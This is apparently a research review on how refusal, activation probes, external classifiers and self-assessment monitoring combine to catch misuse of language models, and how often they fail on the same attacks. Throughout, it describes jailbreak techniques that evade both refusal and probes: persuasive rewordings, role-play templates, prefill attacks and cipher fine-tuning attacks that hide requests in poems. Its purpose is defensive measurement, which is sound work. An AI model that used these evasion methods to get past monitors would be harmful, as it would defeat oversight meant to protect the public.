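Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A probe would have been less convenient than Sonnet 5 for this review, because Anthropic would have had to regenerate the hidden states first.

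### What Google and OpenAI disclose

Google DeepMind has published more than Anthropic about how to design a probe, but much less about what its probes do in production. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, but all their error rates come from test sets. They don't report refusal or escalation rates for live traffic, any attempts by paid attackers to break the deployed system, or which of their designs Google chose.

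The two companies' probes therefore cannot be compared in the form users encounter. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes read only the request, call probes on the model's replies an important direction for future work.

OpenAI has described a cascade with a similar structure. The GPT-5 system card, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, describes the first stage as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is related to biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then examines the biology-related content. The first stage has an easier task than Anthropic's probe, which has to detect attempts at misuse. But it also escalates harmless biology content, such as students' homework, so how much compute it saves depends on how much of the traffic is about biology. The description doesn't specify whether the topic classifier takes the text or the model's activations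 as input, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI uses probes.

### Asking the model to judge its own conversation

In October 2026, Anthropic announced self-assessment, another way to reuse the protected model's computation. After Claude finishes a reply, it receives a hidden instruction to review the whole conversation. Claude then writes a very short verdict that the user never sees. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the verdict can include the kind of harm, the reason for the flag, its priority and whether Claude refused the request.

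Self-assessment closely resembles the suffix probe from Anthropic's 2025 experiments, except that the model answers the added question in words instead of a probe computing the verdict with trained weights. It is slower than a probe that scores each token because it starts only when the reply is complete.

The extra computation is small because Claude has already processed the conversation. Prothom Alo's Bengali-language news report *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* puts it at about ten tokens per check and less than 2% of total compute, compared with up to 16% for OpenAI's safeguards.

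Anthropic has run self-assessment on a large share of Claude's traffic since June, and it is available on every Claude model released since Fable 5. It only monitors conversations. A flag can lead Anthropic to investigate one, but separate real-time safeguards handle blocking.

On Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Business Today reports that the harmful conversations were those flagged by a classifier that is more expensive to run, a detail Prothom Alo omits. The 78% therefore measures agreement with that classifier. It excludes any misuse the classifier missed and counts the classifier's false alarms as misuse.

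An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the expensive classifier flags 800 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment catches 78% of those 800, or 624. Its detection rate across all 1,000 is 62% if it catches none of the other 200 and 82% if it catches all of them, and the published figure is consistent with both.

A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for a system that blocks replies, but more false alarms are acceptable in offline review, especially if staff start with the high-priority cases.

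Anthropic also claims that self-assessment can find misuse that conventional safeguards miss. The 78% figure can't support this, because it covers only cases that another classifier had already found. Some other evidence comes from a test in which researchers left certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data, and Claude caught 90% of them. If this result holds more widely, self-assessment would have an advantage over probes, which often lose accuracy on kinds of input that their training data lacked.

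The other evidence comes from live use, where, in August alone, self-assessment identified more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse linked to a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. A probe trained on weapons or cyber misuse would not have been trained to detect these. A general monitor can therefore uncover serious harm on a large scale, although the number alone doesn't establish that every other safeguard had missed it.

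Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get around its safeguards. The method depends on the protected model's judgement. If a user has gotten Claude to treat a dangerous request as part of a harmless story, Claude may still treat it that way when the hidden instruction prompts it for a verdict.

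## How is shared failure measured, and what would make it maximal?

Refusal and a probe both depend on the protected model's hidden states, so one way of disguising a request may defeat both. Their separate miss rates can't show how often this happens, because two safeguards with the same miss rates may miss the same attacks or entirely different ones.

The usual argument for adding safeguards is that their failure probabilities multiply. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), one safety technique has a 1% chance of failure, while five such techniques have one chance in ten billion of all failing. Adding safeguards reduces risk this much only if they fail independently and harm requires all of them to fail. Refusal and a probe may not fail independently, and in a cascade, a miss at either stage is enough for harm.

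### Joint and conditional miss rates

Let a be the share of attacks that the protected model complies with, and b the share that the probe misses. The joint miss rate J is the share of attacks that get past both. The conditional miss rate J / a is the share the probe misses among attacks that the model complies with. Similarly, J / b is the share the model complies with among attacks that the probe misses.

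J can't be larger than the smaller of a and b, because an attack that gets past both safeguards must get past the stronger one. Maximal dependence is the case where J equals that smaller rate. Suppose the model complies with 20% of 1,000 attacks and the probe misses 5%:

| | Independent | Maximal dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that get past both | 10 | 50 |
| Model complies, probe flags | 190 | 150 |
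| Model refuses, probe misses | 40 | 0 |
| Model refuses, probe flags | 760 | 800 |
| Joint miss rate | 1% | 5% |
| Probe's miss rate when the model complies | 5% | 25% |
| Model's compliance rate when the probe misses | 20% | 100% |

Under maximal dependence, adding refusal to the probe doesn't help, because 5% of attacks succeed with or without refusal. Adding the probe to refusal still cuts the success rate from 20% to 5%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that correlation shrinks the gain from a second safeguard, but the gain is zero only if the second safeguard stops nothing that gets past the first.

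The two safeguards would be maximally dependent if both relied on one internal signal of harm and differed only in their thresholds. For example, the probe might flag a request when the signal is above 2, and the model might refuse when it is above 4. A disguise that lowers the signal to 3 would then get an answer but set off the probe, and one that lowers it to 1 would get past both. The model would never refuse a request that the probe missed, so the table's row for that outcome is zero. Anything that affects only one safeguard can break this pattern, such as an odd phrasing that prompts a refusal but has no effect on the probe.

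### Why a modest correlation can hide complete overlap

Researchers often report overlap as φ, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no outcomes. Alotaibi and Ahmed give its exact relation to the joint miss rate:

J = ab + φ √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b))

In the example, maximal dependence gives φ = (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.087, or about 0.46. On a scale that supposedly runs to 1, this looks like a moderate correlation, yet the model complied with every attack that the probe missed. φ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the highest possible value when b is the smaller rate:

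φ_max = √( b(1 − a) / (a(1 − b)) )

The upper limit on φ can be far lower than 0.46. If the model complied with half of all attacks, including all of the 1% that the probe missed, φ would be only 0.10.

Dividing φ by φ_max solves the problem because the result, (J − ab) / (min(a, b) − ab), is 0 under independence and 1 under maximal dependence. In the example, a joint miss rate of 3% would give 0.5.

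Yang also converts the joint miss rate into a number of independent layers:

n = ln J / ln g, where g = √(ab)

The example gives n = 2 under independence and 1.3 under maximal dependence. Yang applied these measures to detectors that decide whether an agent may carry out an action. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of 560 harmful actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, about half of what each missed alone. Pairing one of the judges with a set of fixed text-matching rules worked better, although the rules alone missed slightly more (13.4%). That pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

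### When overlap hurts and when it helps

Refusal and a probe act in parallel, so an attack has to get past both and overlap makes the system weaker. In a cascade, an attack succeeds if either the probe or the external classifier misses it:

cascade miss rate = m1 + m2 − J

Suppose the probe misses 2% of attacks at its escalation threshold and the classifier misses 5%. If their misses are independent, the cascade misses 2% + 5% − 0.1% = 6.9%. If they overlap completely, it misses only 5%, because the classifier would have missed every attack that the probe fails to escalate. Even with a perfect classifier, the cascade would still miss the 2% of attacks that the probe doesn't escalate.

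(Anthropic's system averages the two scores for escalated cases, so m2 should be the miss rate of that average. The cap still applies.)

False alarms follow the opposite pattern. When either the model's refusal or a blocking probe can turn away a harmless request, fewer are turned away if both make the same mistakes. Different mistakes help in a cascade, which refuses a request only if both stages flag it. Cunningham and colleagues found in 2025 that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. They think the first stage cleared many harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged. They also warn that this advantage on a fixed test may not hold against attackers, who might easily find prompts that don't trigger the first stage.

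A deployed model usually has both arrangements at once, because harm requires the model to comply and the cascade to miss. With the figures above, about 1.4% of attacks succeed (20% × 6.9%) if all failures are independent. If the probe's and classifier's misses overlapped completely, this would fall to 1%. If the model's refusal failures and the cascade's misses overlapped completely, it would rise to 6.9%. Overlap with the protected model's failures therefore matters much more than overlap between the two detectors.

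### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers had to deal with shared failures long before anyone built a language model. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. Suppose a plant has two identical pressure sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown, and each fails at a rate λ. The model splits this rate in two:

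λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Failures in the (1 − β) share affect one sensor at a time. Failures in the β share have a common cause and disable both. If engineers inspect the sensors at intervals of τ, the average probability that neither works when needed is approximately

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

With λτ = 0.01, a single sensor has a 0.5% chance of being out of action. With two fully independent sensors, the chance that both are out of action is 0.003%, a 150-fold improvement. If only 5% of failures have a common cause, that chance rises to 0.028%, which is an 18-fold improvement over a single sensor. Common causes account for nearly nine-tenths of this remaining risk.

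Engineers often estimate β from a checklist. The one in the safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, design diversity and staff training, and gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary.

The beta-factor model is a poor fit for refusal and probes, partly because their miss rates differ. For unequal components, engineers use the geometric mean of the failure rates, but Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the result may be unrealistic if the rates are far apart. In the example where refusal misses 20% and the probe misses 5%, the geometric mean is 10%. Setting β to 1 would then give a joint miss rate of 10%, which is impossible because the joint rate can't exceed the probe's own 5%.

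A more serious problem is that β, the share of failures that affect both safeguards, is fixed. Engineers often model common causes, such as a power surge, as random shocks. Having two sensors that are vulnerable to a surge doesn't make a surge more likely, so β can stay fairly stable. An attacker, however, searches for prompts that both safeguards miss. With a joint miss rate of 1%, an attacker who tries unrelated prompts has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. Once a prompt succeeds, the attacker can reuse or share it, and the joint miss rate among actual attacks rises towards 100% even though neither safeguard has changed.

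Alotaibi and Ahmed make the same objection to these models, which assume a fixed distribution of demands on the system. They recommend treating an estimate from a weak attacker as an upper bound on how different the safeguards' failures are.

The beta-factor model is still suitable for accidents. For example, the setting that stopped Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers from blocking contractors' chats was a common cause that didn't depend on what the user typed.

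### Testing both safeguards on the same attacks

A test of dependence has to record whether each safeguard stops each prompt, even if the other has already stopped it. Attacking each safeguard separately and comparing which harmful requests got through isn't enough, because the attacker may have used one prompt to get a bomb recipe past the model and a different one to get it past the probe, and perhaps neither prompt would work against both. Alotaibi and Ahmed show that the overlap between the requests that get past each safeguard doesn't limit the overlap between the prompts that do.

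The researchers must also decide in advance what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges often sent an action to a human for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if review counted as catching the action and 9.8% if it didn't, and this choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. They face the same question with a probe that only monitors, or that flags a reply after the user has read the harmful part.

The next step is to look separately at the attacks the model complied with, because a detector can have a high block rate without preventing any harm. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a probe on a Llama 2 model blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway.

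Measuring shared failure then requires comparing the probe's miss rate on these successful attacks with its miss rate on refused ones. If the probe misses 25% of successful attacks and no refused ones, as under maximal dependence above, the overlap is obvious. Cunningham and colleagues excluded refusals from their static test of the all-layer probe, so its 1.4% miss rate is close to the miss rate on successful attacks. That figure alone isn't enough to establish dependence, because there is no corresponding figure for refused attacks.

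*Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies detectors of malicious instructions planted in text that a model reads, and compares how often missed and caught attacks succeeded against the model. For two production detectors, 39% to 44% of the missed attacks succeeded, compared with 37% to 46% of the caught ones. The intervals overlapped for every detector and model, so there was no sign that the detectors mainly missed attacks that would have failed anyway.

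This comparison is harder for an exchange classifier. When the model refuses, the reply contains nothing harmful, so a score below the probe's threshold may be correct. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing the probe's scores at the end of the request, before the model has written anything, but that tests only part of what the probe does in deployment.

### Separating shared weaknesses from hard attacks

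Two safeguards can appear dependent simply because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose half the attacks in a test are plain requests and half are disguised:

| | Model complies | Probe misses | Both, if independent within the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Disguised requests | 35% | 9% | 3.15% |
| All attacks | 20% | 5% | 1.6% |

The overall joint miss rate is 1.6%, higher than the 1% obtained by multiplying 20% by 5%, even though the safeguards are independent within each type of request. Researchers who report only the overall rate might wrongly conclude that the probe and the model share a blind spot. An attacker would choose disguised requests regardless, so the 3.15% joint miss rate on those requests matters more for security than the average.

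It is hard to say how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many other detectors missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess overlap between judges, depending on which detectors were included and what counted as a miss.

The attack itself can also create overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated attack several times against a model with no added safeguards, changing only the random seed. Success on individual harmful requests was correlated between runs, with an average φ of 0.62. Two safeguards attacked separately could show a correlation this high without sharing a weakness, so such a test needs a run without safeguards for comparison.

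### How many attacks are enough?

If n independent attacks produce no joint miss, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With 300 attacks, the bound is about 1%. In the running example, that would rule out the 5% rate expected under maximal dependence, but it is about equal to the 1% rate expected under independence. Distinguishing a true rate of 2% from 1% takes more data. With 1,000 attacks, the chance of detecting that difference is a little over 80%.

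Counting only the attacks that the model complies with reduces the sample further. If the model complies with 60 of 300 attacks and the probe catches all 60, the upper bound on the probe's miss rate on such attacks is about 5%.

These bounds assume that each attack provides new information, which thirty rewordings of one jailbreak do not. If the probe recognises the underlying trick, it will probably catch all thirty. Statisticians correct for this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which measures how similar the outcomes are within a group. For groups of m attacks,

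effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated a ρ of 0.69 for repeated attempts at the same harmful request. Variants of one jailbreak may be more or less alike, so this figure is a rough guide. With ten jailbreaks and thirty variants of each, the effective sample size is 300 / 21, or about 14. If the test finds no joint misses, the upper bound on the joint miss rate is about 19% instead of 1%. A test report should therefore state how many distinct attack methods it covers as well as how many prompts.

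### Letting the attacker aim at both

An adaptive test starts from the same measurements but lets the attacker search for prompts that get past both safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a program that repeatedly recombined the most promising prompts. It could return only prompts that the detectors let through, but it kept blocked prompts to recombine. Discarding them would have ended many searches early and made the safeguards look stronger.

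Their results show why the complete system needs its own test. When they attacked six safeguards one at a time, 47% of the harmful requests got past all six, compared with 57% when they attacked the six as a single system. The test also needs more than one type of attack. A separate guard model let through 3% of attacks from the recombining program but 19% from a language model that rewrote the requests, even though the language model made only a thirtieth as many attempts.

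The most informative way to measure whether refusal and a probe fail on the same prompts would be to count the attempts needed to get past the model alone, the probe alone and both together. If the two safeguards rely on the same signal, a prompt that gets past the probe also gets past the model, so getting past both should take about as many attempts as getting past the probe alone. It should take noticeably more if they rely on different signals.

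## Do probes miss the same attacks as the model they guard, or as separate classifiers?

Probes catch many attacks that the protected model has answered. But both miss some of the same attacks, most clearly those that use persuasion, and how much their failures overlap seems to depend on where in the model the probe reads. Probes and separate classifiers also miss partly different attacks, but the best-known evidence for this, from Anthropic, is weaker than it appears.

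### How one disguise could defeat both

The model's refusals and the probe both depend on the same hidden states. If nothing in those states marks a disguised request as harmful, neither the model nor the probe has a basis for catching it. The words of the request are still there, but a simple probe depends on the model's interpretation of them.

Training may make the probe even more likely to miss the same attacks as the model. A developer typically trains a probe on plain harmful prompts and harmless ones, and the protected model refuses nearly all of the plain harmful prompts. The probe could therefore learn to detect either harmful requests or coming refusals, since the two almost always occur together in this data. A probe that had learned to detect coming refusals would miss every jailbreak that got past the model. A developer who tested it only on plain requests wouldn't discover this,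 because it would do very well on them.

### How a probe could catch what the model lets through

Recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, and an attack may interfere with only the second. Safety training has to connect the model's internal signs of a harmful request to a refusal. If an attacker breaks that connection, a probe may still be able to detect the signs.

The protected model still has to understand a disguised request, or the attacker won't get a useful answer. If a user sends a question in code, the model must decode it somewhere in its layers. A small text classifier that wasn't trained on the code may process the question as gibberish or harmless text. A probe can use the decoded content to detect the attack, but only if the hidden states also represent that content as harmful.

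Probes can also fail when the model doesn't, in which case the model may still refuse. For example, typing errors can disrupt a probe that reads a single token even when the model's output stays fluent. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real user inputs contain typing or grammatical errors.

### Where harm and refusal appear in the hidden states

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of these arguments. It studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark its end and start the reply. Without these tokens, refusal rates for plain harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% on Llama 2, from 96% to 59% on Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% on Qwen2. This suggested that a refusal forms only after the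 request has ended.

Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the hidden state at the last token of the request with the one at the last of the fixed tokens. At each position, they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then measured which average a new state h resembled more:

s = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

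Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model wrongly answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the fixed tokens, the pattern reversed, and the states grouped by whether the model would refuse.

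The position a probe reads from may therefore strongly affect which failures it shares. The last token before the reply is the worst place to read, because a successful jailbreak makes the model's state there resemble its state for a harmless request. A probe that reads the end of the user's message should depend less on whether the model would refuse. A probe that combines all the tokens can use evidence from both positions, and which it relies on more would depend on its training examples.

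To check whether these directions affect the models' judgement, Zhao and colleagues added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the models to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states made the models switch to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". If both directions simply encouraged refusal, they would have had the same effect.

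The comparison isn't perfectly even. The refusal direction had almost no effect when applied only to the request, so the researchers applied it to every input token. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They also used different question templates for different models. They present the work as an existence proof for small models and say larger ones might differ.

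The layer a probe reads seems to matter as well as the position. *HARC* (2026) compared harmfulness and refusal directions layer by layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and found that they lie close together in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. It found a similar pattern in five model families. Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probe reads the middle layer, so if Gemini resembles these models, a probe on a later layer might share fewer failures with the model's refusals. It could still be less accurate overall.

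*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a classifier for a diffusion language model, which starts with a reply made entirely of blanks and fills it in over several steps. The classifier reads the hidden states of the reply before the model has filled in any words. Its median score was 0.9984 for harmful requests that the model then answered and 0.0079 for harmless requests that it then refused. A classifier that only predicted refusals would have produced the opposite pattern. However, a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917, so the classifier probably picks up some signs of refusal.

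A detector that looks for signs of refusal may still work when an attack suppresses the refusal. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced which hidden states contribute to a refusal across layers and tokens. They found a sparse pattern that often persisted after an attack had suppressed the final refusal signal. A detector that reads this earlier pattern improved jailbreak detection for several types of attack on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. Inputs in code were a boundary case, which casts some doubt on the idea that a model's decoding always helps a probe.

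### Attacks that the model had already answered

Because harm and refusal have separate directions, a probe might catch successful jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a detector called Latent Guard. It averages s over all layers at the last token of the request and flags the request if the average is above zero. It uses averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples instead of trained weights.

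The test compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an external classifier with 8 billion parameters, on attacks that the guarded models had already failed to refuse. There were four kinds of attack: nonsense suffixes that a program had optimised to prevent a refusal, persuasive rewordings, role-play templates, and plain harmful requests. The table converts the published accuracies into miss rates, with Latent Guard's first and Llama Guard 3's second.

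| Successful attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffix | 0% / 0% | 9.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 2.2% |
| Persuasion | 58.4% / 100% | 35.0% / 93.2% | 25.0% / 82.2% |
| Role-play template | 0% / 24.0% | 0% / 50.0% | 46.5% / 8.6% |
| Plain request | 6.1% / 54.5% | 40.7% / 62.7% | 45.4% / 40.6% |

Latent Guard's figures measure what matters most here, its miss rate on requests that the model had already let through. They rule out complete overlap for every attack and model in the table, because even on persuasion against Llama 2, Latent Guard caught more than 40% of these requests. But the overlap could still be large. On Llama 3 and Qwen2, Latent Guard missed over 40% of the undisguised harmful requests that the models had answered.

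Persuasion comes closest to the shared failure described above. Suffixes and templates generally suppressed the refusal signal but often left the harm score high. Persuasive prompts sometimes also pushed the harm score below zero, so the internal state at the end of the request looked harmless. One example presents a request for a plan to break into a government database as a strictly educational exercise for "great technological minds".

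The table has no miss rates for similar attacks that the models refused, so it can't show how much the failures depend on each other.

The detector's false alarms also make some of its results look better than they are. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the Llama 2 version flagged 65% of the safe messages, while the versions for the other two models flagged 16% to 20%. An operator would have to raise the threshold a lot, and the detector would then miss more attacks. Zhao and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, so some of the attacks they counted may have produced nothing useful to an attacker.

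Some misses come from a lack of examples rather than missing information in the model. On another public moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version caught 20% to 51% of the unsafe texts in each category. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of examples, such as 50 from the category under test, it caught 83% to 95%, although this may have raised its false positive rate. The harmfulness direction varies considerably between kinds of harm, while the refusal direction stays much the same. For hate, harassment and violence on Qwen2, the average cosine similarity to the other categories was 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.89 for refusal. A probe trained specifically on weapons or hacking might therefore rely less on the general refusal signal than a probe for all harms would.

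A prefill attack can't affect a probe that reads only the prompt. The attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here are the steps", and lets the model continue. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a probe scored prompts as equally harmful whether models answered them under this attack or refused them. This result was guaranteed, because later text can't change the hidden states of earlier tokens. The guarantee doesn't cover the reply's tokens, so the attack could affect a probe that also reads the reply.

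The result of Google DeepMind's story test is less encouraging. Kramár and colleagues kept only stories that drew a harmful response, so their selected probe's miss rate of 42.5% is close to its miss rate on attacks that the model fails to refuse. That is about five times its miss rate on plain attacks. The probe may share a weakness with the model's refusals, or its training data may just have lacked this style of writing. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't include the other stories for comparison.

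### Requests in cipher

Attacks written in cipher can test whether a probe benefits from the protected model's ability to decode them. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) studied an attack on services that let customers train their own versions of a model. The attacker first teaches the model a cipher with harmless examples, then trains it to answer harmful requests in that cipher. Afterwards, the model may still refuse a dangerous question in plain English but answer the same question in cipher.

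The researchers made several such versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Some ciphers are easy to recognize, such as a shuffled alphabet or a string of character codes. Others look like ordinary, harmless text to a reader who doesn't know the scheme. In EndSpeak, the message consists of the last word of each line of a poem, and in StartSpeak it consists of the first words.

Youstra and colleagues trained a single probe on hidden states from many versions of the model, some fine-tuned for harmless purposes and others taught a cipher. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token in layer 32. They compared it with two prompted classifiers, one using the fine-tuned model and the other using a Claude Sonnet model. Both prompts included some examples and instructions to watch for hidden messages. The miss rates below come from harmful requests in cipher.

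| Cipher | Seen in the probe's training? | Probe | Fine-tuned model | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character codes | Yes | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| StartSpeak | Yes | 0% | 12.6% | 54.2% |
| New shuffled alphabet | Only other alphabets | 3.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| EndSpeak | Only StartSpeak | 0.7% | 11.5% | 19.3% |
| Letters as grid positions | No | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

OpenAI's moderation classifier, which had no instructions about ciphers, missed at least 99.8% of the requests in each cipher. Claude caught every request in the recognizable ciphers, probably because its instructions told it to reject encrypted messages, so it didn't need to decode them. It did much worse on the poems. The probe's advantage is therefore largest where the text shows no sign of being encrypted, as the decoding argument predicts.

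The fine-tuned model also knew the cipher, but when asked for a verdict it missed more of the poems than the probe did, so knowing the cipher evidently isn't enough to catch them. The attacker had trained this model to cooperate with harmful requests, which may have impaired its stated verdicts more than its hidden states.

But these results have a serious gap. Every enciphered request in the test was harmful and came from a model that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, so the probe could have scored just as well by detecting the cipher or the corrupted model instead of the harm. The researchers could easily have included harmless enciphered prompts, since the first stage of the attack uses them for training.

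Another result in the paper makes this explanation more plausible. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers, and adding a single family of ciphers to its training data improved it dramatically. If the model converted enciphered requests into the same internal form as plain ones, the plain-text probe should have worked much better. Youstra and colleagues think the improvement shows that the model represents harm independently of the cipher. But the probe would also have improved if it had simply learned to treat ciphers as a sign of misuse.

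The same ambiguity affects their finding that many directions carry the signal. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the hidden states, fitted another and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 probes separated harmful from harmless inputs almost perfectly. If all of these directions represent harm, an attack that hides the signal along one of them leaves many others that a probe can use. But two groups of inputs that differ in something as obvious as whether they are in cipher would probably also be easy to separate along many directions.

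The experiments do support the more basic claim that the attack works only if the model understands the request. Youstra and colleagues dropped two stronger ciphers from their tests because the fine-tuned model couldn't produce harmful answers in them. They also found that the gap between reasoning in plain text and in cipher shrinks as models get larger. Larger models are therefore easier to attack this way, and their hidden states should contain more of the decoded request. It is still an open question whether a probe would flag that content as harmful without being trained on similar ciphers.

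These miss rates are probably close to the miss rates for requests the model failed to refuse. Youstra and colleagues kept only ciphers for which the attack worked, and they cite a success rate of 99.4% for EndSpeak in earlier research. If the model answered nearly every enciphered request, it also failed to refuse nearly every request the probe missed. Youstra and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the probe.

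### Different misses from a separate classifier

An external classifier doesn't read the protected model's hidden states, so there is no direct reason for it to miss the same attacks as a probe. Miss rates alone can sometimes prove that one detector catches attacks another misses. If detector A misses 40% of a set of attacks and detector B misses 20% of the same set, B must catch at least half of the attacks that A misses.

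By this rule, the Gemini probe and the prompted classifier each caught attacks that the other missed. On the stories, the selected probe missed 42.5% and prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%, so Flash must have caught at least 51% of the stories that the probe missed. On known jailbreaks, Flash missed 8.7% and the probe missed 2.4%, so the probe must have caught at least 72% of those that Flash missed.

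The probe reads the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so both detectors depend on the same network. Asking that network for a verdict gave quite different answers from applying a probe to its hidden states. A probe's miss therefore doesn't prove that the protected model was unable to recognise the harm. (The instruction to the prompted classifier also changes its hidden states, so the two detectors aren't reading identical ones.)

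In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the external classifier Llama Guard 3 missed every persuasive prompt that had worked on Llama 2, while Latent Guard caught 41.6% of them. In the cipher tests, the probe must have caught at least 96% of the EndSpeak requests that Claude missed. These figures share the weaknesses already described, especially the Llama 2 detector's many false alarms and the lack of harmless ciphered requests in the cipher tests.

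### Rank correlations at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues looked for differences in another way in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They scored the recorded weapons attacks with the all-layer probe, the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller external classifier, then calculated the Spearman rank correlation for pairs of detectors. This sorts the n attacks by each detector's score and compares their positions:

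ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an attack's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the detectors put the attacks in the same order, and 0 means that there is no overall relationship. The correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier was lower than the correlation between the two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe uses signals that complement those of the external classifiers, and that its errors are more independent.

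However, the correlation measures agreement across all the scores, not agreement about which attacks the detectors miss. Suppose three detectors score ten attacks, and each misses the two it scores lowest. Detectors A and B give the same two attacks the lowest scores, but B ranks those two in the opposite order and also reverses A's order for the other eight. The squared rank differences sum to 170, so ρ is −0.03, even though A and B miss the same attacks. Detector C ranks the attacks as A does, except that it swaps A's lowest two with the next two. The sum is then 16 and ρ is 0.90, but A and C miss none of the same attacks.

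This is a serious problem for Anthropic's data because misses were rare. The probe's miss rate was 1.4%, so it missed at most about 100 of the roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges. The correlation therefore depends almost entirely on how the detectors ranked attacks that the probe caught. It is still suggestive, since detectors that agree less in general may well agree less about the hardest cases, but it can't replace a count of the attacks that both detectors missed.

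Several differences between the probe and the external classifiers could also explain the lower correlation, since each could change the order of the scores. The probe reads a different model from the ones underlying the external classifiers. It is linear, while they are full language models. It was trained on a large classifier's probabilities, while they were trained on the standard labels. A linear probe on Haiku's own hidden states would help separate the effect of the protected model from the effect of using a probe.

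Anthropic built all three detectors and trained them on the same exchanges. This probably makes them more alike, so another company's classifier might differ even more from the probe. However, the recorded attacks came from people who were not targeting the probe. If they were trying to evade external classifiers like the ones compared here, the test would contain more attacks that such classifiers tend to miss, and the probe would seem to catch more of those misses than it might after attackers had studied it.

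### Why combining a probe with a classifier helps

Cunningham and colleagues then combined the detectors in pairs by taking a weighted average of their scores:

combined score = α z₁ + (1 − α) z₂

With every pair's threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly, though it took more compute.

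The researchers chose α for each pair on the same attacks that they used to measure its performance, so no pair could do worse than its better member, because α could be set to 0 or 1. This bias probably matters little for the best pair, because equal weights worked nearly as well as the chosen ones. It may matter more for the modest improvement from combining the two external classifiers.

A simple model shows why a lower correlation would help. Suppose each score is the true degree of harm plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of the two detectors have correlation r. The error of their average has a standard deviation of

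σ √((1 + r) / 2)

When two detectors' errors have a correlation of r = 0.9, averaging reduces the error by only 2.5%, compared with 13% at r = 0.5. Among detectors that are equally accurate alone, those that make different mistakes are therefore better to combine.

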